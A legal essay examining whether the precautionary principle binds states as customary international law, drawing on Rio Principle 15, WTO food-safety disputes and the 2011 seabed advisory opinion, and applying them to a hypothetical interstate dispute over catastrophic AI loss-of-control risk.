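# The precautionary principle in customary international law and uncertain catastrophic risk from AI

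## Precaution, prevention and custom

The precautionary principle is the idea that scientific uncertainty about a serious or irreversible threat does not justify delaying measures against it. It developed in environmental law, where governments often had to decide about a chemical or a fishery before scientists knew how much harm it did. Sergio Amador Hasbun (2009), in *The Precautionary Principle in the SPS Agreement*, traces it to German environmental policy of the 1970s and the word *Vorsorgeprinzip*, roughly "the principle of foresight". German officials then promoted it at a series of conferences on North Sea pollution. At the 1990 conference in The Hague, governments agreed to act against certain persistent and toxic substances even without scientific proof that emissions caused the suspected effects. Nicolas de Sadeleer, in *The principles of prevention and precaution in international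 law*, counts some 60 multilateral treaties that now contain the principle.

Those treaties bind the states that joined them, for the activities they cover. Lawyers disagree about whether precaution also binds all states as customary international law, the unwritten law that arises from what states do and accept as legally required. Most of that debate concerns the environment, and artificial intelligence, a recent addition, fits into it awkwardly.

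Suppose a company in State A is training a very capable AI model. The government of State B fears that the company will lose control of the model and that the harm would reach everyone, including B's people. Experts disagree about how likely this is. B asks whether A is breaking international law.

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) report that there is no scientific consensus on the probability that AI will destroy humanity, and that most experts who warn of this call the risk unclear rather than high. In a 2022 survey they cite, a large minority of AI researchers, over a third, believed that AI systems could cause a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war this century.

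International law excuses a countermeasure, meaning an otherwise unlawful act by an injured state, only if it responds to another state's prior breach and aims to end that breach. If state A has breached no obligation, state B has no legal ground for countermeasures, however reasonable its fear.

### The wording of Principle 15

Most discussions of precaution start from Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Its first sentence is a general instruction that states "shall" apply the precautionary approach widely, and "according to their capabilities", to protect the environment. The second, operative sentence provides that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for putting off "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". Each of these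 phrases narrows the principle.

The Rio Declaration is not a treaty, so the word "shall" in Principle 15 does not by itself bind states. In *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011), an opinion on deep-sea mining, judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea called Principle 15 a non-binding statement, but found that later mining regulations had made it binding on states that sponsor seabed miners. They added that precaution is also part of those states' general obligation of due diligence, the duty to make reasonable efforts to prevent damage, and so applies to them even outside the regulations. A state that sponsors no seabed mining has to look beyond the wording of Principle 15 to its other obligations to tell whether it is bound.

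Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration applies to threats of serious or irreversible damage, so a grave but repairable harm qualifies. Some treaties have a lower threshold. De Sadeleer points to the 1992 conventions on the North-East Atlantic and the Baltic, whose parties must take precautionary measures when they have "reasonable grounds for concern" or "reason to assume" that a substance may do harm, even if the harm would not be serious. Unlike these conventions, Principle 15 sets no threshold for the strength of the evidence. Taken literally, "threats" could cover anything from a well-supported hypothesis to a rumour.

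The uncertainty clause only prevents a government from citing incomplete science as a reason not to act when it would otherwise have acted. The government can still decline for other reasons, such as that the measure costs too much or would not work, and the clause does not specify which measure to choose. The clause also refers to a lack of *full* certainty, which presupposes at least some evidence.

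The term "cost-effective" was a late addition. Amador Hasbun compares Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration with a 1990 ministerial declaration from Bergen, which has the same trigger and nearly the same structure but refers simply to "measures". The Rio wording therefore allows a government to answer a demand for action by disputing the cost. The Rio Declaration does not define the term. Economists usually call a measure cost-effective if it achieves a given level of protection at the lowest cost, which is a weaker test than requiring its benefits to exceed its costs. The difference is large under deep uncertainty, because nobody can calculate the expected benefit of averting a harm whose probability is unknown, but it may still be possible to compare the costs of two safeguards.

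ITLOS noted that the phrase "according to their capabilities" allows demands to differ between states. A wealthy state with a large regulatory staff has to do more than a poor one.

Finally, both sentences concern the environment. Their stated purpose is to protect it, and the measures they mention are measures against environmental degradation. An AI system that escaped human control might wreck ecosystems along with everything else, but that is not B's main fear. Druzin and colleagues argue that precaution has expanded to cover any existential risk to humanity. They may be right, but the wording of Principle 15 does not establish this, so they need support from elsewhere in international law.

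### Prevention, precaution and the quarrel over a noun

Lawyers distinguish precaution from the older idea of prevention by what the decision-maker knows about the risk. In de Sadeleer's account, prevention deals with risks that experts can assess and calculate, while precaution deals with risks they only suspect. Stopping a factory from discharging a chemical known to kill fish is prevention, whereas restricting a new chemical because a few laboratory results hint that it might disturb the hormones of fish is precaution. Prevention also covers unlikely risks, as long as experts can state the odds. If engineers put the yearly chance that a dam will fail at one in ten thousand, reinforcing the dam is still prevention.

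De Sadeleer lists several reasons why the probability of a harm may be unknown. The relevant sciences may be too immature to explain cause and effect. There may be too many variables to isolate the influence of each, however good the research. Or the data may be absent, outdated or contradictory. All of these plausibly apply to loss of control over an advanced AI model, since it has never happened at the feared scale and experts disagree about both the mechanism and the likelihood. So B's complaint is one of precaution, and B would be wrong to argue as if A were ignoring an established danger.

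The line between prevention and precaution is blurry in practice because knowledge comes in degrees, but which side a case fell on used to matter a great deal. In the *Trail Smelter* award of 1941, the starting point of the law on cross-border pollution, the arbitrators held that a state may not let its territory be used to injure another by fumes if the injury is serious and shown by "clear and convincing evidence". A state in B's position could not have come close to meeting that standard.

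A second distinction, between a precautionary "principle" and a precautionary "approach", has caused more argument than it deserves. According to de Sadeleer, those who prefer "approach", including American policy-makers, hold that precaution is not legally binding, while European Community institutions have preferred "principle". He calls this a semantic squabble, and the documents support him. A 1991 African convention on hazardous waste uses both terms in the same provision. The seabed mining regulations have "approach" in English and "principle" in French. In its July 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, wrote "precautionary approach or principle". The choice of term is some evidence of what a government wanted when it negotiated a text, but it does not settle whether the government is bound.

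### How much precaution demands

People who invoke precaution can mean claims of very different strength, and an argument that supports one of them may do nothing for another.

In its weakest form, precaution permits a government to restrict something without waiting for conclusive proof of harm. Amador Hasbun reports that some scholars read Principle 15 this way, and importing countries rely on this version in trade disputes when they ban a food whose dangers are unproven. Critics suspect that such bans are often disguised protectionism. This version would help A defend restrictions on its AI company if somebody challenged them, and it would help B defend a ban on the finished model within its own borders. It gives B no grounds for complaint if A does nothing, because a state doesn't have to use a permission.

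To bring a complaint, B needs precaution to be a duty, so that a state breaks the law if it fails to act. The moderate form of this duty forbids a state from ignoring an uncertain risk. The standard statement of it is in the 2011 seabed opinion, which held that a sponsoring state fails to meet its obligations if it disregards "plausible indications" of risk, even though the scientific evidence is insufficient. On this version, A has to investigate the danger and respond appropriately. It does not have to stop the training run, and a serious programme of testing and supervision might be enough.

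The strongest version of the precautionary principle forbids an activity until its proponents show that it is safe. The World Charter for Nature, a 1982 United Nations text quoted by Amador Hasbun, comes close. Under it, proponents of an activity likely to pose a significant risk to nature must show that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage, and where they do not fully understand the potential adverse effects, "the activities should not proceed". This puts the burden of proof on the company. If the Charter were binding law and extended to AI, B would have an easy case, since nobody claims to understand fully what a much more capable model would do. But the same could be said of most new technologies. If de Sadeleer is right that scientists can never eliminate some uncertainties, a rule that demands full understanding would stop many activities that nobody wants to prevent.

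The text of Principle 15 best fits the moderate duty. "Shall not be used as a reason" is an odd way to phrase a permission, since a permission does not remove an excuse. But it also falls well short of a ban, because a state can comply by taking proportionate measures while the activity continues.

### Unwritten law and how courts describe it

A treaty would be the simplest basis for a claim against A, but there may not be one that helps. Druzin and colleagues describe the Council of Europe's AI convention, adopted in May 2024, as the first binding international treaty on risks from AI, but find that it does not specifically address existential risk. So B has to look to unwritten law.

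Under the International Law Commission's *Identification of customary international law* (2018), custom forms when states generally follow a practice and accept it as law. This acceptance, called *opinio juris*, distinguishes law from habit. For example, governments routinely roll out red carpets for visiting presidents, but the practice is not custom because they do not believe the law requires it. A customary rule binds states even if they have never signed a treaty containing it, with a narrow exception for a state that persistently objected while the rule was forming.

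The International Court of Justice treats treaty rules and customary rules as separate even where their content overlaps, but it accepts that treaties can record a custom or help one develop. The 60 or so treaties that include precaution are therefore ambiguous evidence of custom. A government may accept precaution in a convention on the Baltic because it wants a cleaner sea, without believing that the law already required it to take precautions there or elsewhere.

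General principles of law are a separate source from custom, with a different test. Under the International Law Commission's *General principles of law* (2025), adopted on second reading in 2026, such a principle exists if the community of nations recognises it. It may derive from national legal systems, as when courts across the world apply much the same domestic rule, or it may form within the international legal system. The second category is contentious, partly because it is hard to distinguish from custom, and a lawyer who cannot prove practice and *opinio juris* might be tempted to relabel the rule as a general principle. The distinction between custom and general principles matters to the AI debate because Druzin and colleagues base their argument on precaution as a general principle, combined with the right to life in human rights law. De Sadeleer describes precaution as a new general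 principle of international law, but Amador Hasbun calls that claim strongly debated.

The customary duty to prevent harm is much less in doubt. It requires a state to stop activities under its jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm to other states or to areas beyond national jurisdiction. Principle 2 of the Rio Declaration contains a version of this duty for environmental damage, and the states participating in the climate proceedings generally agreed that the duty exists.

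Courts judge compliance by due diligence, which requires a state to make reasonable best efforts but not to guarantee the result. A state that regulated carefully has met this standard even if harm occurs. In the seabed opinion, ITLOS reasoned that it would be unreasonable to hold a state liable for every violation a private company commits on its territory, but equally unsatisfactory to excuse the state entirely because a private company's acts are not, as a rule, acts of the state. The state is therefore responsible for its own conduct as a supervisor, which includes making adequate rules, monitoring private operators and enforcing the rules against them. The tribunal added that the standard is stricter for riskier activities, and that measures that were once enough may stop being enough as knowledge improves. In the example, then, B has to show that A's government fell short in overseeing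 the company, not just what the company is doing.

Much of the authority for these statements comes from advisory opinions, which are courts' answers to legal questions from international bodies. The Council of the International Seabed Authority, which administers deep-sea mining, requested the 2011 opinion, and the UN General Assembly requested the one on climate. Advisory proceedings have no defendant, and the opinions do not bind states as a judgment binds the parties to a case, but they still carry weight. The environmental law organisation ELAW, in *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), describes the climate opinion as an authoritative interpretation of existing law. Courts also build on each other's opinions. In 2025 the International Court of Justice expressly agreed with what the seabed judges had written about precaution in 2011.

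If the judges have described a customary duty correctly, that duty binds A as custom, even though the opinions themselves are not binding. A can still argue that the judges got the law wrong, but its more promising reply is that the two courts were answering questions about seabed mining and greenhouse gases, not AI.

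## The WTO hormones ruling and the question it left open

Much of the argument over whether the precautionary principle is customary international law goes back to a trade dispute about beef. In the 1980s the European Communities, the legal forerunner of the European Union, prohibited farmers from fattening cattle with growth hormones and banned meat from treated animals. The six hormones at issue were three natural ones (oestradiol-17β, progesterone and testosterone) and three synthetic ones (trenbolone acetate, zeranol and melengestrol acetate [MGA]). The ban applied to both European and imported meat, though vets could still use some of the hormones as medicines. It hit North American exporters hard because about 70 per cent of the beef produced in the United States and Canada came from hormone-treated cattle.

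Both countries complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), where a three-person panel hears a case first and the Appellate Body hears appeals on points of law. The panel found against the ban in August 1997. The Appellate Body ruled in January 1998, in *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)*.

The case depended on the Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement), a WTO treaty on trade restrictions that protect people, animals and plants from unsafe food, pests and disease. Under Article 2.2, a government may not maintain such a restriction "without sufficient scientific evidence". Under Article 5.1, it must base the restriction on a risk assessment, and Article 5.2 lists what the assessment must consider. Article 5.7 makes an exception where the relevant evidence is insufficient. The government may then act provisionally on the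 information it has, as long as it looks for more and reviews the restriction within a reasonable time.

The Communities expressly declined to rely on Article 5.7, so they had to satisfy Article 5.1. But most of the studies they submitted concluded that the hormones were safe if farmers followed good veterinary practice.

According to the WTO judges' account, the European Communities argued that the precautionary principle was already "a general customary rule of international law", or at least a general principle of law, and that it governed how a state assesses a risk as well as how it manages one. On this view, a government could satisfy Article 5.1 without showing that scientists everywhere agreed on the existence or size of the danger, and it could set a cautious health standard when the science conflicted.

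The United States replied that precaution was an "approach" whose content could vary with the context, not customary international law. It argued that the SPS Agreement already made room for precaution in Article 5.7, and that invoking a principle "cannot create a risk assessment where there is none".

Canada agreed that precaution had not yet become part of international law, but called it an emerging principle that might in future "crystallize" into a general principle of law. It did not say the same about custom. Still, if the status of precaution can change over time, as Canada accepted, a 1998 ruling on it can become outdated.

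### What paragraphs 120 to 125 decided

The panel had found that even if the precautionary principle was customary law and could help to interpret the treaty, it would not override the explicit wording of Articles 5.1 and 5.2. The Communities asked the Appellate Body to reverse this finding.

In paragraph 123 of the report, the Appellate Body observed that academics, practitioners, regulators and judges were still debating the status of precaution, and that some regarded it as a general principle of customary environmental law. The Appellate Body found it "less than clear" whether WTO members had widely accepted precaution as general or customary law. It declined to decide this "important, but abstract, question" because it considered doing so "unnecessary, and probably imprudent".

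The Appellate Body doubted the evidence that precaution had been accepted as custom, but it did not decide whether it was custom. A lawyer for State A would therefore overstate the ruling by citing it as proof that no customary rule exists. Citing it as recognition of an environmental custom, as a lawyer for State B might, would also overstate it, because the judges were only reporting what some people thought.

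The same paragraph includes a remark less favorable to B. The Appellate Body wrote that the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation", at least outside international environmental law. The judges were cautious even within that field. In a footnote, they cited the International Court of Justice's decision a few months earlier in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube. That court accepted that new environmental norms had developed, but it did not name precaution as one of them and did not let it override the two states' treaty to build the dams. A claim about AI would fall outside environmental law, where precaution had the most support.

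In paragraph 124, the Appellate Body found that the treaty does not list precaution as a ground for justifying a restriction that breaches its other provisions. But the principle "finds reflection" in Article 5.7, and in the preamble and Article 3.3, which recognise a government's right to choose a higher level of protection than international standards imply. When a panel decides whether a government has enough evidence, it should bear in mind that responsible governments commonly act with "prudence and precaution" where damage to human health could be irreversible, for instance where lives are at stake. The panel must still follow the ordinary rules for interpreting treaties unless the treaty clearly directs otherwise. In paragraph 125, the Appellate Body therefore agreed with the panel that precaution "does not override the provisions of Articles 5.1 and 5.2".

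This explains why the judges could leave the customary question open. States may generally agree by treaty on rules that differ from custom, and those rules then govern their relations with each other. Even if the precautionary principle were custom, it would therefore have given way to the specific words of the SPS Agreement. In the example, A and B have no treaty that sets the terms for supervising AI developers, so B doesn't face this obstacle, but it still has to show that the custom exists.

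### Theoretical uncertainty and respected minorities

The rest of the report deals with how much scientific evidence a cautious government needs, and the Communities did better on this question than the result suggests. The panel had at one point treated risk as probability. The Appellate Body objected that the treaty refers to the "potential" for harm, which means possibility, and it found no basis for requiring a minimum size of risk. It also held that the relevant risk includes both what a laboratory can measure and what people face in ordinary life.

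In paragraph 186, however, the Appellate Body agreed with the panel that the kind of risk a government assesses under Article 5.1 does not include the uncertainty that "theoretically always remains" because science can never prove that a substance will not someday cause harm. If it did, any ban would pass, since the same doubt applies to every food.

Once that minimum is met, a government does not need a majority of scientists behind it. In paragraph 194, the WTO judges accepted that a risk assessment may set out minority views as well as the mainstream one, and that a split among qualified scientists may itself indicate uncertainty. Governments usually follow the mainstream, but a responsible one may act in good faith on "a divergent opinion coming from qualified and respected sources". The judges thought this especially defensible where the danger is life-threatening and people perceive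 it as clear and imminent. The restriction must still have a rational relationship to the assessment, meaning that the assessment reasonably supports it.

The European ban failed that test on its facts. The strongest expert evidence for the Communities came from Dr Lucier, one of the experts advising the panel. He estimated that about 110,000 of every million women would get breast cancer, and that one of those cases would come from eating meat containing oestrogens used as growth promoters. The Appellate Body calculated that, if he was right, up to 371 people in the European Union could get cancer this way. But he had not based his estimate on his own studies of hormone residues in meat or on any he had supervised, and the Appellate Body would not let that single opinion outweigh studies that had examined the residues and found them safe.

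The Communities also relied on monographs by the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which showed a general cancer risk from the hormones. The judges found the monographs relevant but not specific enough, because they did not examine residues in the meat of treated cattle. There was almost no evidence on the hormone MGA.

Finally, the European Communities argued that farmers might misuse the hormones and inspectors might fail to detect the misuse. The panel had excluded most such concerns from risk assessment as a matter of principle. The Appellate Body called this a fundamental legal error and held that a government may consider the risk that safeguards will fail. The Communities still lost on this point because nobody had assessed how likely misuse was or how much harm it would do.

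### Insufficient evidence and the cases after 1998

*Japan–Apples* (2003) was about fire blight, a bacterial disease of fruit trees. Japan refused American apples from any orchard if inspectors found the disease there or within a 500-metre zone around it. The United States argued that mature apples without symptoms do not spread the disease, and the panel found it unlikely that they would. Japan replied that the panel should have judged the evidence in the light of Japan's own cautious approach to risk. The WTO's Appellate Body disagreed, holding that a panel has to assess the facts objectively and need not give precedence to the importing country's view of them.

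Japan invoked Article 5.7 in the alternative. The Appellate Body restated that a government must meet all four of the article's conditions. The relevant evidence must be insufficient, and the government must act on the pertinent information available, seek the further information needed for a more objective assessment, and review the measure within a reasonable time. Japan did not meet the first condition, because scientists had studied fire blight for some 200 years and the panel's experts had strong and growing confidence in the results.

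The Appellate Body distinguished insufficient evidence from scientific uncertainty. Evidence is insufficient when there is too little of it to carry out a proper risk assessment. Uncertainty can persist after a great deal of research, because studies conflict or leave some doubt, and it does not by itself permit reliance on Article 5.7. Prevost (2005) calls the decision a landmark because it was the first to address the requirement that evidence be insufficient, and argues that, like earlier rulings, it confined precaution in the SPS Agreement almost entirely to Article 5.7.

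Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration does not make this distinction, since its phrase "lack of full scientific certainty" covers both conditions. If a tribunal applied the distinction to loss of control over AI, the result would be hard to predict. The literature on loss of control is growing, but no one has observed it at the feared scale, so a government could plausibly argue that the evidence is insufficient for a proper assessment.

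The Communities made the customary-law argument again in *EC–Biotech* (2006), a case about genetically modified crops. They argued that precaution had "by now" become a fully fledged and general principle of international law, citing the World Charter for Nature, the Rio Declaration, several treaties, statutes in Australia, New Zealand and Switzerland, and decisions of the Indian Supreme Court.

The United States answered that precaution had no single agreed formulation, and that without clear content it could not guide a state's conduct and so could not be a rule. It also argued that states could not be said to follow precaution in practice, or out of a sense of legal obligation, when its own supporters defined it differently. Researchers' counts of the principle's versions give this argument some support. *Is It Possible to Provide Evidence of Insufficient Evidence?* cites David VanderZwaag,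 who found fourteen interpretations, and Per Sandin, who found nineteen.

In paragraphs 7.86 to 7.89 of its report, the WTO panel followed the Appellate Body's example and declined to decide whether precaution was a principle of general or customary law, because it did not need to do so to resolve the case. It found that the legal debate was still going on and that no international court had yet authoritatively recognised precaution as such a principle. Many treaties and national laws contained the principle, but most of them concerned the environment. Scholars disagreed, and questions remained about what the principle meant. The panel's survey was accurate for 2006, but it predates the 2011 seabed opinion and the 2025 climate opinion.

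The same report shows why the Communities kept making this argument. A tribunal interpreting a treaty must take into account other rules of international law that apply between the parties. The panel took this to mean rules that bind every party to the treaty, in this case all WTO members. If more than one reading of the treaty is permissible, the tribunal should choose the one that better fits those other rules. The Communities also relied on the Convention on Biological Diversity and its Biosafety Protocol, which both contain precautionary language. The United States had joined neither, so the panel was not required to consider them. A customary rule would normally have bound the United States anyway. It could not have overridden the SPS Agreement, but it might have decided a close question of interpretation.

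The national bans at issue in *EC–Biotech* failed much as the hormone ban had. According to InforMEA, a database of environmental law, the panel found that there was enough evidence for a risk assessment. Article 5.7 therefore did not protect the bans, and none of them had the assessment that Article 5.1 required. The panel did describe Article 5.7 as an autonomous right rather than an exception to the rest of the treaty, which seems to favor precaution. However, Oliva (2006) reports that critics found the analysis "tangled" and that its implications remained uncertain.

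Meanwhile, the Communities kept restricting hormone-treated meat, and in July 1999 the United States and Canada obtained permission to retaliate with duties on European goods. Peck reports that the Communities then gathered the results of seventeen scientific studies and obtained three opinions from their own scientific committee. In 2004 they brought a case of their own, arguing that they had removed the unlawful measure and that the American duties should end. The contents of the WTO's *United States – Continued Suspension* (2008) show that this time their appeal relied on Article 5.7 as well as Article 5.1.

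The Appellate Body upheld the finding that the European Communities had not proved a violation by the United States because, according to InforMEA's summary, they had not established that the offending measure had been removed. The trade-law commentary *Administrative Law Tools and the "Mood" of the Appellate Body decision* (2008) found the ruling remarkable for its care over the standard of review, the burden of proof and due process. The ruling added little on precaution. *Of Apples and Oranges and Hormones in Beef* cites it alongside the 1998 report for the proposition that the precautionary principle is reflected in Article 5.7. Ten years after the first ruling, it was still undecided whether the principle was customary international law.

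### Permission and duty in litigation

In all these cases a government had restricted a product and wanted to keep the restriction. Nobody argued that the Communities were obliged to ban hormones, or that the United States broke the law by letting its farmers use them. The litigants invoked precaution to show that a restriction was permitted, but State B needs it to impose a duty.

If the Appellate Body had declared precaution a customary rule in 1998, in the form the Communities proposed, the rule would have allowed governments to set cautious standards when scientists disagree, but B could not have derived a duty from it.

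A state that must take precautions is also allowed to take them, so the European Communities could cite texts written as duties, such as Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, to argue that they were allowed to take precautions.

The American objection about vagueness also has more force against a duty than against a permission. A vague permission leaves a government unsure how far it may go, whereas under a vague duty it cannot tell what it has to do, and another state may accuse it of a breach it could not have foreseen. B therefore has to say what conduct the law required of A, and the WTO cases do not help with that.

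The hormones ruling would matter most if A itself restricted AI imports, for example by barring foreign models above a certain level of capability, and the exporting country challenged the ban at the WTO. The SPS Agreement would probably not apply, since the definition of risk assessment used in the hormones case refers to additives, contaminants, toxins and disease-causing organisms in food, drink and animal feed. A would then have to defend the ban under the general trade agreements, which contain exceptions for measures necessary to protect human life or health.

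Falling outside the SPS Agreement could be an advantage for a restriction on AI. In a comment on *Japan–Apples*, Neven and Weiler emphasise that the Agreement constrains measures to reduce risk even when they are neither discriminatory nor protectionist, so a food regulator with honest motives can still lose a dispute. Whether an even-handed restriction on AI would face equally strict review depends on which other agreement governs it.

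A panel in such a case might well borrow from the hormones reasoning, and much of it would help A. A would not have to show that most AI researchers expect a catastrophe, because a respected minority can be enough. It could point to the danger that a developer's safeguards will fail. It could also remind the panel that governments commonly act with caution where the damage would be irreversible, as human extinction would be.

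The weak point in A's case would be its lack of specific evidence. A survey of researchers' estimates of the chance of disaster resembles Dr Lucier's figure, an expert judgement that does not rest on a study of the particular risk. General arguments about advanced AI resemble the cancer monographs, which dealt with the hormones as a class and not with residues in meat. A's case would be much stronger with an assessment of the models it had banned, covering what they can do, how they might escape control and why a lesser restriction would not be enough.

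If B complains about A's inaction, A may quote paragraph 186 to argue that the danger is merely theoretical. The paragraph does not establish that, because the Appellate Body was interpreting one article of a food-safety treaty and describing the doubt that remains about any substance, however safe it looks. B can avoid the objection by identifying a way in which A's company could lose control of its model and offering some evidence for it. Arguing only that nobody can prove the model safe would rely on the kind of uncertainty that the Appellate Body refused to treat as a risk.

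## The 2011 seabed opinion

The WTO's judges left the status of precaution undecided because they could resolve their cases without settling it. In 2011 a different court said more about it, although it did not have to settle the question either. The case began because Nauru, a small Pacific state, was worried about the cost of an accident at sea.

Potato-sized nodules that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese lie on the deep ocean floor, beyond the jurisdiction of any state. Lawyers call this region the Area. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) declares it the common heritage of mankind, and the International Seabed Authority controls who may mine it. A private company can get a contract from the Authority only if a state that has joined the Convention sponsors it.

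Nauru and Tonga each sponsored such a company in 2008. *Advisory Opinion of the Seabed Disputes Chamber* (2011), David Freestone's commentary for the American Society of International Law (ASIL), puts Nauru's population at under 10,000 and its GDP at $34 million. Nauru had assumed it could limit its own liability for any damage the company did. In March 2010 it proposed that the Authority seek an advisory opinion on the point, warning that a developing state might otherwise face "losing more than it actually has".

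The Authority's Council replaced Nauru's detailed questions with three general ones. It asked what obligations a sponsoring state has, how far the state is liable when a company it sponsors breaks the rules, and what measures the state must take. The eleven judges of the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a separate judicial body within ITLOS, answered unanimously on 1 February 2011.

The Convention binds states, not companies, so a sponsoring state accepts a "responsibility to ensure" that its company follows the rules, and it has to use its own laws to do so. The Chamber stressed in paragraph 78 that no state has to sponsor its companies. Under the Convention, nationality or control is not enough to link a state to a miner. The state must also decide to sponsor the miner and sign a certificate assuming responsibility, and State A has made no such decision about its AI company.

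The Chamber made three statements about precaution, which commentators often treat as one. They concern the Authority's mining regulations, due diligence and the development of customary international law. Each rests on a different source of law and covers different conduct.

### The mining regulations

In 2000 the Authority issued regulations on exploring for nodules, and in 2010 it issued regulations on exploring for sulphides, which are deposits around hot springs on the sea floor. Both require sponsoring states and the Authority to follow Principle 15. The Chamber could therefore treat the principle as binding on them, although it comes from a non-binding text (paragraphs 125 to 127).

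This is the least controversial of the three statements, because states that joined the Convention also accepted the Authority's power to make rules for miners. Its scope is narrow for the same reason. The Chamber noted in paragraph 130 that the obligation applies to prospecting and exploration for those two kinds of mineral. It expected the Authority to repeat or develop the approach when regulating other minerals and commercial mining.

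In 2012 the International Seabed Authority adopted regulations for a third mineral, cobalt-rich crusts. *The Precautionary Approach in the Advisory Opinion Concerning the Responsibilities and Obligations* (Kelly, 2018) reports that these regulations repeat the precautionary approach. But Berman, Owley and Broad (2026) report that the Authority missed its July 2025 target for finishing the commercial mining regulations, which were still in draft.

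The regulations also place a weaker duty on the companies than on the states. The standard contract for sulphides requires the company to apply a precautionary approach only "as far as reasonably possible". *From the Depths* (French, 2011), the fullest critique of the opinion, points out that the Chamber quoted this qualification without comment.

### Precaution within due diligence

In paragraph 131 the Chamber turned to the Convention itself and held that precaution is "an integral part of the general obligation of due diligence of sponsoring States", an obligation that applies even outside the regulations. A state therefore has a duty to prevent damage by the company it sponsors even where the science is insufficient, as long as there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

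The Chamber used the words "even outside the scope of the Regulations" about sponsoring states. It extended their duty of precaution to everything the companies they sponsor do in the Area, including activities that the Authority had not yet regulated. It did not say that precaution is part of every state's duties on every subject.

Even so, the extension had practical effects. The standard contract for nodules did not mention precaution, but the Chamber held in paragraph 134 that a sponsoring state must still use its own law to make the company take precautions. Berman and colleagues explain that the Authority may have to consider, and provisionally approve, an application for commercial mining before the regulations are finished. If that happened, the sponsoring state could not use the missing regulations as a reason to ignore uncertain damage, because its duty under paragraph 131 comes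 from the Convention.

The Chamber gave little explicit reasoning for this step. It cited a 1999 order about bluefin tuna, in which the tribunal had told the parties to act with "prudence and caution", and it called the link between due diligence and precaution "implicit" there. Its own account of due diligence a few pages earlier provides better support. In paragraph 110 it described due diligence as an obligation to "exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost". In paragraph 117 it applied a stricter standard to riskier seabed activities. Prospecting is generally less risky than exploration, and exploration less risky than mining, so the required care increases at each stage. Different minerals may also call for different standards.

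Precaution follows almost directly from that account. A state that has a credible warning of damage but waits for conclusive proof before acting is not making its best possible efforts to prevent the damage. This argument requires only an existing duty to prevent damage and an ordinary view of what careful conduct involves, so it does not depend on the precautionary principle being customary law.

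The phrase "plausible indications" originated in paragraph 131, and French finds it troubling. Principle 15 refers to threats of serious or irreversible damage, whereas that paragraph mentions only potential risks. He considers this a much lower threshold than almost any other version of precaution sets, and finds nothing in the regulations or the Chamber's reasoning to justify it.

French considers two explanations. The first is that the Chamber may have meant a looser form of precaution within due diligence. He rejects this because the judges said that "the precautionary approach" itself was part of due diligence. The second is that the Chamber may have thought the deep sea, as a sensitive environment, needs stricter protection. He doubts this too, since the regulations simply refer to Principle 15 and the sulphides contract is, if anything, lenient. He concludes that the phrase was at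 best an unfortunate attempt to say the same thing in other words.

The objection is fair as far as the reasoning goes, but it combines two thresholds, one for how bad the possible harm must be and one for how strong the evidence must be. Paragraph 131 is less demanding than Principle 15 about the harm. Principle 15 gives no standard for the evidence, and "plausible indications" provides a rough one. The missing reference to serious damage hardly matters for AI, because the catastrophe B fears would meet any test of gravity, and A and B would instead disagree about the evidence.

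### The trend towards custom

The Chamber addressed customary law only in paragraph 135. It observed that a growing number of treaties and other instruments contain the precautionary approach, and that many of them reflect the wording of Principle 15. In its view, this "has initiated a trend towards making this approach part of customary international law".

A trend towards custom means that a practice has not yet met the test for a customary rule. By contrast, ten paragraphs later the judges described environmental impact assessment, a study of a project's likely effects before it begins, as "a general obligation under customary international law". They repeated that finding in the formal answers at the end of the opinion. Those answers also include the statements about the regulations and due diligence, but they omit the trend.

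The evidence for the trend is thin. French notes that the Chamber relied on a general summary of developments and did not examine state practice and *opinio juris* in detail, though he adds that courts often find custom this way. The Chamber counted treaties without asking whether the states that signed them thought the law already required precaution. It also treated the Authority's regulations and the sulphides contract as reinforcing the trend. These show that states were willing to accept precaution for seabed mining, but a state might want an express rule because it doubts that the general law already contains one.

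The remaining support came from *Pulp Mills*, a 2010 International Court of Justice judgment in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay about mills on a shared river. The court had remarked that a precautionary approach "may be relevant" to interpreting and applying the treaty governing the river. The Chamber suggested reading this remark in light of Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which concerns other relevant rules of international law. The Communities had relied on the same provision in *EC–Biotech*.

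The argument seems to be that Article 31(3)(c) brings in rules of law, so if the International Court thought precaution relevant to the river treaty, it may have regarded precaution as one of those rules. Precaution would then have bound Argentina and Uruguay in some form, possibly as custom.

Each step is open to doubt. The International Court said only that precaution "may" be relevant. Article 31(3)(c) also covers treaty rules, so precaution could have bound the two states through another treaty they had both joined. And a court can use a principle to interpret a treaty without treating the principle as binding. French mentions scholars who explain courts' use of precaution this way, as a general principle or as soft law, meaning a text that guides states without binding them. He thinks the Chamber's reading may prove the more radical one.

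The argument also has a problem on either reading of *Pulp Mills*. If the judgment treated precaution as an existing rule of custom, precaution was already law in 2010, and the Chamber should have said so instead of describing a trend. If it did not, Article 31(3)(c) adds nothing to the argument.

The Chamber did not need to rely on a trend toward customary law to answer the questions before it. South Korea had argued, in a submission reproduced in ITLOS's *Written statements*, that defining a sponsoring state's obligations amounted to interpreting a treaty. The Chamber did exactly that in paragraph 131, before it mentioned the trend. If a later court decided that precaution had never become custom, the finding on due diligence would still stand.

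Some accounts obscure this. Anton, Makgill and Payne (2011), in *Seabed Mining*, reverse the order of the opinion by describing the trend first and then reporting that, "in light of" its findings, the Chamber concluded that precaution is part of due diligence. This makes B's case look weaker than it is, because A could then attack the due diligence finding by denying that precaution is custom.

### How commentators received it

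Environmental lawyers mostly welcomed the opinion. Freestone called it historic and thought recognizing a trend was perhaps its most significant point on precaution. Kelly went further in a volume for the tribunal's twentieth anniversary. She reported a fair amount of agreement that Principle 15 had become customary law, though it had no uniform interpretation, and believed the opinion had considerably strengthened the principle's status.

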